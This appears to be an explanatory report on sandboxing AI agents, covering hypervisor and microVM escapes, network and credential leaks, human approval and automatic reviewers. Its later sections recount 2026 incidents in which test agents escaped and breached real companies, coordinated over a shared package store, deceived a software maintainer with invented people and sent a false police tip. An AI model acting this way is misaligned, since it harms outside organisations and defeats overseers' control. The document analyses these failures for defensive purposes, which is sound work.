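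Other evidence suggests that the result was not a fluke. By April 2026, the security company Calif had used Claude to find a different escape from QEMU. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an attack that lets an ordinary program in a vulnerable VM run code on the host. The researchers needed only a handful of prompts to produce the attack. The flaw was in QEMU's simulated graphics hardware, which a VM usually doesn't need if it only runs code.

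Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent did not escape, but it crashed the host through other flaws in the Linux kernel, all of which were fixed in the newest source code. Dinaburg considers Firecracker a much harder target but thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time.

### Escapes from Firecracker

Firecracker had already had a serious flaw. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* reports that Anthropic disclosed CVE-2026-5747 to Amazon on 7 April 2026. The flaw let code with root privileges in a microVM crash Firecracker and possibly run code on the host. Amazon patched it quickly, and none of its own services were affected. Edera, which sells a competing design, argues that AI tools will now find flaws in even the smallest programs of this kind faster than people can fix them. But a program of 50,000 lines still gives attackers much less code to search than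 one of 1.4 million.

On 18 August, the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million in rewards for breaking its sandbox, which runs customers' code and AI agents in Firecracker microVMs. Vercel relies on the microVM as the main barrier, with a container inside it as an extra layer. In early October, it confirmed that the researcher Paulos Yibelo had gained root on the host from inside a microVM through a zero-day in KVM, and paid $50,000, the maximum for a single report. Vercel had not reported any real attacks, according to *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026). As of 5 October, neither the affected versions nor the details of a fix were public.

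*Firecracker VM Escape*, which Yibelo published in November, describes another demonstration, which used a kernel flaw called PwnEscape to run code as root on the host from inside a Firecracker microVM. Reports differ on where the flaw is. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) places it in the kernel's code for network connections, while Linux Magazine calls it a KVM flaw. It is unclear whether this is the flaw that Vercel paid for.

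These results show that a microVM still depends on the host's Linux kernel. Firecracker replaces QEMU's large collection of devices, but both use KVM, which is part of that kernel. KVM had several serious flaws in 2026, including Januscape, the two in Dinaburg's third round, the one Vercel confirmed, and ITScape, which affects computers with Arm processors. As late as May, Declaw wrote that only one escape through KVM had ever been shown publicly. Operators who use microVMs therefore have to patch the host's kernel as promptly as those who use containers.

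There is less direct evidence about gVisor. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security company Escape, reports that AI agents broke out of badly configured containers but not hardened ones, whether or not those used gVisor. Because the hardened containers without gVisor also held, the test doesn't show how much gVisor added. Anthropic wrote in May that gVisor and the hypervisors in its products had been dependable, while its own newer software had failed. Older software can still be unsafe, as the 16-year-old flaw in KVM shows.

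### Why hardware side channels survive all three designs

A side channel is a way to learn secret data from the effects of a computation, such as the time it takes, instead of reading the data directly. Programs on the same processor share parts of it, including the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If one program changes what is in the cache, another may be able to detect the change by timing its own memory accesses.

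Modern processors also guess what a program will do next and start the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, used these traces to read memory that should have been off limits.

QEMU, Firecracker and gVisor are exposed to attacks through the processor because the software they separate runs on the same physical chip. A VM's second set of memory tables controls which addresses a guest can use, but it does not stop the guest from measuring time or affecting shared parts of the processor. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a malicious guest could slowly read secrets from QEMU's memory on several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. Linux's developers responded by making the kernel clear some of the processor's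 stored predictions about which code will run next when it switches from a guest to a device program such as QEMU.

Such repairs slow the computer down, which is why some people switch them off, as Dinaburg had. Even then, GPT-5.6-Cyber could not make the processor flaws work reliably enough for an escape. Side channels usually leak data slowly and do not give an attacker control, but a slow leak can be enough to steal a password or encryption key because these are short. Operators can install processor and kernel updates, keep the protections on, and avoid running code from different owners on the same processor core. To avoid sharing a chip altogether, they need separate hardware.

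### What the seL4 proofs show

Testing can find flaws in a hypervisor, but it can't show that none are left. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what a precise description requires. The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel that can serve as the basis for a hypervisor.

Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires, and checked every step by computer. The work took about 20 person-years. The proof rules out whole classes of common error in that code, including writing past the end of a memory area, the kind of mistake behind several of the escapes described above. Researchers later proved that, for certain processors and settings, the specification prevents one program from changing or reading another's data without permission. They also extended the proof from the C code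 to the compiled program that the processor runs.

The proofs assume that the processor works as its makers describe, and the original proof also assumed that the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. They do not rule out leaks through timing, so a side channel can still reveal data on a system whose code has no errors. A proof for one type of processor does not automatically apply to another, or to a version of the kernel with extra features.

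The proofs also cover only the kernel. A guest still needs simulated disks and network cards, and the programs that provide them are usually unverified. seL4 can keep each of these programs in its own compartment, so a flaw in one would do less damage than a flaw in KVM, which runs with full control of the host. But if an administrator gives a guest access to all the host's files, as Cowork's VM had, a correct kernel will allow that access. Operators also can't simply replace Linux with seL4, because ordinary Linux programs need a guest Linux system on top of it.

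### The NCSC's advice on hypervisors and containers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre ranks these boundaries in much the same order as the 2016 NCC Group study. For separating customers who do not trust each other, its cloud guidance favours hypervisors that use the processor's virtualisation features and advises against relying on containers alone.

The tests of 2026 support that order, but they also show that virtual machines vary widely in how well they protect the host. For an agent that only runs code, a microVM with no display, no unneeded devices and no shared folders except the agent's working folder gives an attacker far less to exploit than a general-purpose VM. The host's kernel and the device program both need prompt updates. Because unknown flaws remain, the host should also hold as little as possible that an escaped agent could misuse, such as passwords, keys or other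 customers' data.

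## What can get out of a sandbox that has not been broken?

Data, passwords and harmful files can leave a sandbox whose isolation is working as designed. An agent needs some contact with the outside to be useful, so its operator leaves openings. The usual ones are a network connection, keys to online services, folders shared with the host, and outside programs that use what the agent produces. If a prompt injection takes control of the agent, the attacker can use these openings too. Patching the kernel or moving the agent to a virtual machine doesn't close them.

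Operators can narrow each opening, but this takes work and makes the agent less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation.

### Network access

A coding agent uses the network to download packages, copy a project from a code-hosting site or call a language model. If network access is unrestricted, code in the sandbox can send any file it can read to any server and can attack other systems, including those on the company's internal network. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for the cloud company Vercel, Tuttle (2026) writes that isolation alone contains "the process, not its consequences".

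The usual defence is egress control, a set of rules on which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. The strictest rules block every address not on an approved list. Vercel applies its rules on the host, so code with root access inside the microVM can't switch them off. When the code opens an encrypted connection, Vercel's firewall reads the requested site's name from the unencrypted start of the exchange and compares it with the list. The rules can also change during a job. For example, an agent can download packages while setting up a project and then lose network access before it runs any code it has generated.

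A list of approved addresses interrupts the agent whenever it needs an address that nobody foresaw, so a short list doesn't work for an agent that has to research a question on the open web. An approved address can also be dangerous. If the list includes a site where anyone can upload files, an attacker can have the agent upload data from the sandbox there.

A filter may also leave a route open. Before a computer connects to a site, it looks up the site's numerical address by sending the name to a DNS server. The lookup eventually reaches the server responsible for that name, so an attacker who runs that server can receive data hidden in the name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in virtual machines, checked web traffic against the approved list but forwarded lookups for any name.

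In October 2026, the security start-up AIR announced a less obvious gap in Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that AIR's researchers had code in the sandbox send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that computers use to prove their identity. The way the server handled the certificate triggered a request that carried the data to the attacker's server. The code did not break out of the microVM, but the network filter failed because it controlled only the sandbox's own connections, and the sandbox never contacted the attacker directly.

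Vercel had no fix as of 13 October. AIR said Vercel had asked for time because it did not know how to repair the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had misused the flaw but could not rule this out. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes from AIR alone. Until a fix exists, operators can reduce the risk by approving fewer servers and keeping sensitive data out of the sandbox.

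### Credentials inside the sandbox

To use a private service, an agent needs a credential, such as a password or an API key (a secret string that identifies a program's owner to the service). If the key is in a file or environment variable in the sandbox, any program there can copy it, and a thief can keep using it after the sandbox shuts down.

The sandbox provider Daytona had this problem in April 2026. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), its tools kept a customer's key in a process's memory inside the sandbox. The standard setup also let users act as root without a password, as a convenience for developers. Anyone with a command line in the sandbox could therefore read the key and impersonate the customer. Daytona fixed the flaw the day it learned of it.

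A safer design keeps the key on the host. The code sends its request without the real key, and a proxy (a program that passes on network traffic) adds the key on the way out, but only if the request is for an approved destination. Vercel and Docker Sandboxes both work this way. The code can't copy the key, but it can still use it while the sandbox is running. If the key allows deleting a project, a hijacked agent can delete the project without reading the key. The key should therefore have as few permissions as possible, and Vercel's firewall can limit it further to particular kinds of request. Someone has to write these rules for every service, and the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to insert the key.

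Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. They require a service that keeps issuing new ones, and a long job may stop if its key expires partway through. Another approach ties each permission to a task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes PORTICO, a research system that withdraws each permission as soon as the agent completes the part of the job that needed it.

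### Folders shared with the host

Most agents have to change their user's files, so the sandbox shares at least one folder with the host. An agent can damage or leak anything in that folder. The usual defence is to share only the project the agent is working on and to make any other necessary folder read-only. The agent then can't use files elsewhere that might help unless the user moves them or widens its access.

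The host must enforce these limits. Claude Cowork's limit on folders failed because the guest kernel enforced it, and Docker Sandboxes had a related flaw. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), Docker Sandboxes made a folder read-only for the container inside the virtual machine but not on the underlying connection with the host, so code without special rights could write to the folder by a different path.

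An agent can also work on a copy of the files, so that the originals change only after the user accepts the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes that paper's proposed remedy as a file system that holds changes back for review and can restore earlier versions. This gives the user more to review, and it can undo a deletion but can't recover data that has already leaked.

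### Programs outside that trust the agent's files

Some files in a software project serve as instructions for other programs. A settings file, for example, may specify which program a code editor runs when someone opens the folder. An agent that can write only inside the project can therefore still get a program outside the sandbox to run its code.

In July 2026, the company Pillar Security published seven findings about coding agents, most of them of this kind. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes flaws in OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The table also mentions Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code.

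| Product | Why the boundary failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An editor extension ran a Python program that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox recognised Git's settings by their usual folder name, but Git also accepts other names | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
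| Codex | A supposedly safe command could do harm when used with certain options | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a reward |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything that was not on a list of forbidden actions | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
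| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could send commands to Docker, which ran outside the sandbox | Different for each product |

Lisichkin (2026) reports in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* that three teams responded differently to the Docker finding. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as "informational" because Codex blocks access to such services unless the user's settings allow it. The attack on Cursor also required a user to have turned on network access. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

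Google considered the Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because a user would first have to trust a project containing a hidden prompt injection or be deceived in some other way. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them, but argues that opening such a project is an everyday risk with these tools. Developers often work with code from strangers, so the condition Google relies on is weak protection.

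Pillar sells a product that monitors what programs do with files an agent has written, so it benefits from drawing attention to this problem. But the vendors confirmed most of the flaws. The finding about Antigravity's list of forbidden actions differs somewhat from the others because it concerns a weak sandbox more than a deliberate opening.

Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval before an agent changes a file that can start a program outside the sandbox. They also advise running such programs in the agent's sandbox where possible, and blocking access to powerful background services. These measures can interfere with ordinary work. A developer may want the agent to change how a project is built and tested, an extension may not work inside a sandbox, and an agent without access to Docker can't build container images.

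Even with all these measures, someone will usually run the agent's finished code outside the sandbox, because that is why they asked for it. If the agent has hidden something harmful in the code, only a review or a test in another sandbox can catch it before then.

### When a check is out of date

A time-of-check-to-time-of-use error happens when software checks something, the thing changes, and the software then acts as if the check still applied. Suppose a manager carefully checks and approves a contract, then leaves it on a desk. If someone replaces a page before an assistant posts it, the company sends a contract that nobody approved.

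The same can happen to an agent that reads a web page, decides which button to press and presses it after the page has changed. The defence is to repeat the check immediately before acting, or to prevent any change in between. Repeated checks slow the agent down, and it can't prevent changes to someone else's website. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that a combination of three defences, tested on 66 tasks, reduced the share of runs with such an error only from 12% to 8%.

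Docker Sandboxes had an error of this kind in the system that protects keys. The product can use a "kit", a ready-made agent configuration that often comes from a third party. The kit lists the addresses that should receive the developer's key, and the developer approves them once. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that Docker recorded the approved addresses but never checked them again. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), a later version of the kit could name an attacker's server, and the proxy would send the real key there without the developer's approval.

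The virtual machine again worked as designed, and the flaw was in the proxy outside it. Docker introduced the flaw on 15 September 2026 and fixed it on 30 November in version 0.55.0. Kennedy had demonstrated it with a dummy key, and nobody had reported a real attack. An attack would have been hard for a developer to notice, because Docker's log recorded the connection as allowed but did not show that it carried a key.

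Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project when they open it. Two earlier flaws let a project act before the user had answered. One let the project's code run, and the other let a malicious project steal API keys. Anthropic has fixed both.

### What researchers have not yet tested

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* covers 39 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and identifies five gaps. None of the papers compares isolation with access control (rules on what an agent may do) in the same test, so an operator can't tell from this research whether a stronger sandbox or tighter permissions would stop more attacks.

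Researchers also tend to test their defences against attacks they designed themselves, rather than methods that have defeated real products. One team tried to get around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published, and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the method. None of the papers on isolation or access control tests its own defence against these methods.

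The survey also finds that research on out-of-date checks has developed separately from research on malicious tools, although both involve software that approves something once and goes on trusting it. A defence from one field might work in the other. The lists of forbidden commands suggest that people make mistakes when they write rules, but every paper on enforcing rules assumes that the rules are correct.

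The remaining gap is that an agent can use a permission it legitimately holds to do something nobody requested. In one test, Claude Code never did this when the instructions stated the limits of the task, but did it in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. None of the access-control papers addresses this problem.

The survey's search was not exhaustive, and eight of its 17 categories contain a single paper, so some of the work that seems to be missing may exist. The survey is stronger evidence that researchers rarely compare their methods than that they never have.

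### From a web page to a data leak

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a program to the newest version of a payment library. The agent opens the library's help page, where an attacker has posted a comment containing a prompt injection, an instruction to send the project's settings file to an outside address as part of a "compatibility report". The settings file contains a key to the company's customer database.

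The attack first passes through the network opening. Egress control stops it if the help page is not on the approved list, but the agent needs that page to do its job. Claude Code's automatic review scans incoming text for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any, though the scan can miss an attack.

If the agent obeys, it reads the settings file. If the real key is kept on the host, the file contains nothing an outsider can use. If the file contains a short-lived key, the attacker has to use it before it expires, but an automated attack may be fast enough to do so. Neither measure protects source code or customer records, since these do not expire.

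The agent then tries to send the file. Egress control blocks this if the attacker's address is not on the approved list, but not if the attacker chose an approved site that accepts uploads or knows of a gap like the one in Vercel Sandbox. Human approval could stop the transfer in these cases if the product asks before sending and the developer notices that the task does not call for such a report.

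An attacker could bypass the sandbox's network rules by telling the agent to change a file that the developer's editor will later run. The editor is outside the sandbox and uses the host's network connection. To stop this attack, the developer would have to refuse the change, or the editor would have to run the file in a sandbox.

### How well does human approval work?

People catch few dangerous requests when an agent asks for approval often. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

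The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the experiment when it replaced most approval requests with an automatic reviewer. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session.

Records of real use also suggest that people approve many requests out of habit. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. These figures are not fully comparable, because most requests are harmless and a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, users evidently do object when a decision is large enough to consider. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the requests altogether by starting with permission checks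 switched off.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, most commonly access to the internet or connected tools. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, which is not a significant difference. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either, since the rate was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who had not. The percentages are self-reported and come from an unrepresentative sample, so they may not apply to developers in general.

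Part of the problem is that approval requests can leave out what users need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of its 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not give enough information for a sound decision, typically showing the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

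Automatic review avoids fatigue but makes other mistakes. According to Anthropic, when an earlier version of its reviewer wrongly let an action through, it had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic also reports that in an outside company's test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with automatic review on. Only 0.09% succeeded with no reviewer and no approval requests, so nearly all of that result comes from the models' own resistance. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

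Human approval is therefore most useful for a few important decisions, such as adding a network address, releasing a key or changing a file that an outside program will run. The request should show what will change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking closely. This doesn't prove that the comparisons made them more careful, but the comparisons did give them something specific to check.

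## What happened when AI agents got out of real test environments?

The *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, describes an early case that did no harm. A pre-release version of o1 was taking a hacking exercise in which it had to obtain a secret string from another container, but that container had failed to start. The model searched the network and found that it could send commands to the Docker daemon on the test's host machine. It used the daemon to start a new copy of the container, then read the secret from that copy.

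The boundary failed because of a wrong setting on the host, and blocking access to the daemon would have closed the route. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting. It also observed that when the model found its task impossible, it gained extra access to finish it. In 2026, agents also gained extra access to finish tasks on the real internet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

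On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, without the filters that normally block attack requests. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but those running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage.

OpenAI wanted the test environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, each agent worked in its own container and downloaded packages through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran Artifactory inside its research network, where many agents shared it. Artifactory was connected to both the agents and the internet, because it had to fetch the packages.

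The agents got out of the test environment through zero-days in Artifactory, then entered Hugging Face using login keys that people had exposed online and flaws in its dataset-processing software. They also used Artifactory as a message board to share what they found.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained root access to at least one. They also gained administrator-level access to a group of Hugging Face's machines, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They used accounts and an application belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

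Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. At that point the company did not know whose agents were responsible, and it had found no changes to public models or datasets. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

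When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, the models refused because their filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead used an openly available model on its own machines, and it recommends that other companies have one ready before an incident.

### Why the agents did it

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

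In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the models were looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic grader worked. Many had been given a task that could not be solved as intended. They had found a way to work out the secret strings they were supposed to capture, but expected the grader to also check how they got them. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

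Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. The researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's account of how it responded, so the information about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to make itself look worse.

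### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Staff traced this to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
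| 5 July | An Artifactory outage, then signs that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and removed a password that the agents shared; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory's access rights | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The early July repairs held for less than two days. The rebuilt Artifactory came online on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, but the agents found others in the same program.

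The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, not the attack on Hugging Face. That day, agents also escaped from an Artifactory container and became root on the machine running it by using a flaw in the Linux kernel, which the container shared with that machine. The flaw was already public, so updating the kernel promptly might have prevented the escape. Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster.

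California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The earlier warnings appear to support this, since OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory. But OpenAI can point out that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

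### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI began moving the containers in this research environment into microVMs and cutting off their outgoing connections. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. JFrog also repaired Artifactory, and Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for one new version credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

For the longer term, OpenAI is putting two separate layers of network control around high-risk tests, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding network, so that a single broken service should no longer let an agent escape. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and reports that the company paused part of the training of its newest models while it improved security. As of 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

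OpenAI also expanded a system in which a model reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. It had such monitors before the incident but did not use them on these tests. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made that estimate after studying the incident closely, so the monitors may be less effective against a new kind of attack.

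### Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A wider search of about 481 million records turned up no further case as serious, but in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed, which it disclosed on 9 September.

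All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The agents therefore did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside organisations | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
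| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | Continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, including one at a security company | Continued, reasoning that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | An unrelated company's application | Stopped once it concluded the target was real |

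The fourth incident happened in January, about six months before Anthropic discovered the mistake. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the attacks either.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, after learning more, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

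Telling an agent in its prompt that it is offline does not disconnect it, and can give it a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as telling the agent not to use the internet, instead of as claims about the environment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic added a monitor that blocks an agent's attempts to leave a test before they are carried out, and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. Partners that test unreleased models without the usual filters must now check that the sandbox is sealed before every test and have the model try to escape under supervision. They must also make sure that each task can be solved, because an agent that faces a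 broken task is more likely to look for a way around it.

Anthropic also tested a second monitor that checks a model's records for sabotage and recklessness after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic says the monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

### Incidents in which testers had allowed internet access

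In July 2026, the UK's AISI was running hacking tests with internet access, so that agents could download tools, and with the models' usual filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unapproved actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

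The agents stayed inside their virtual machines and used an internet connection that AISI had given them, so no sandbox failed. On 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. AISI is also adding finer control over outbound traffic and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

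Anthropic reported less severe cases in October from its tests and internal use of Claude. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that models submitted forms they should not have, got around restrictions on public data, and used basic software flaws to run commands. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

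Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This removes the agents' route to live sites but also makes the tests less realistic, since an agent that will work on the web has to be tested on some version of it.

### How the causes compare

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies.

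The table compares the causes of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

| Incident | Main cause | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| o1, 2024 | Wrong configuration | Blocking access to the Docker daemon |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Giving agents no service that could reach the internet |
| Container escape at OpenAI, 19 July | Published kernel flaw | Probably a kernel update |
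| Anthropic's four incidents | Wrong configuration | Disconnecting the tests, as intended |
| AISI | Access granted on purpose | Limits on which sites agents could use |
| Anthropic's October cases | Mostly access granted on purpose | Tests without live internet access |

The causes overlap. OpenAI's agents needed zero-days, but OpenAI had also given many agents the same password and let them all use a program connected to the internet. AISI granted access deliberately, but in some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules.

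### Would better configuration have been enough?

On one reading, better configuration would have prevented most of these incidents. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, for the security company Sophos, treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as failures of containment and argues that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. The o1 case and Anthropic's four incidents support this reading most clearly, because a correct setting would have closed the route in each. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been disconnected as planned. AISI's case fits if configuration includes the decision to allow open internet access.

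The OpenAI case fits less well because correct settings do not remove an unknown flaw. The agents got out again soon after OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about. A stricter design with no path to the internet might have stopped them, but OpenAI would have had to give up live package downloads before it knew Artifactory was unsafe.

On the other reading, wrong settings are so common that nobody should assume they are absent. Anthropic's incidents also support this reading. Two companies with security expertise each assumed that the tests were offline, and the mistake lasted for months. Anthropic then reviewed its own recent tests and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox, but it found several more wrong settings that models had used. None of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

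Both readings can be true, since one explains past failures and the other concerns how to plan. Operators are safer planning around the second. A mistake in one setting should not be enough to connect an agent to the internet, so a separate control outside the sandbox should also block the connection. Operators also need to test the boundary from inside the sandbox. Anthropic and Irregular would probably have found their mistake if someone had tried to reach a public website from the test machine.

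These incidents don't show how often agents misbehave in everyday work, because nearly all the serious ones happened in tests where agents were told to hack something and the usual filters were switched off. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software used in its public products cut the models' tendency to attack the test's infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's October cases were milder, but some came from internal use, so the problem also occurs outside hacking exercises.

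## What does an air gap protect against, and how do air gaps fail?

An air gap stops attacks that have to arrive over a network, including attacks on flaws nobody has discovered yet. It doesn't stop harmful data that someone carries across on a USB drive, in a software update or inside new equipment. An AI agent therefore can't reach into a disconnected system from outside, but code the agent wrote elsewhere can still get in if a person installs it.

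### What counts as an air gap

According to synac's *air gap*, an online glossary entry, two systems have an air gap between them if they have no physical connection and data passes between them only manually, under human control. For example, a person might carry a disk from one computer to the other. *DiskFiltration* (2016), a paper on leaking data from isolated computers, also rules out wireless links, so a computer with working Wi-Fi has no air gap even without a cable.

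Security vendors use the term more loosely. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* includes "operational air gaps", which keep some connections and control them with firewalls and monitoring. TechTarget's *air gapping* describes "logical" air gaps, which separate systems on the same network using tools such as encryption and access rules. IBM's *What is an air gap?* adds cloud versions, and acknowledges that logical and cloud air gaps are less secure than physical ones. None of these variants meets the strict definition, so a buyer should ask what still connects the two sides.

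| Arrangement | What still links the two sides | How an attack could cross |
|---|---|---|
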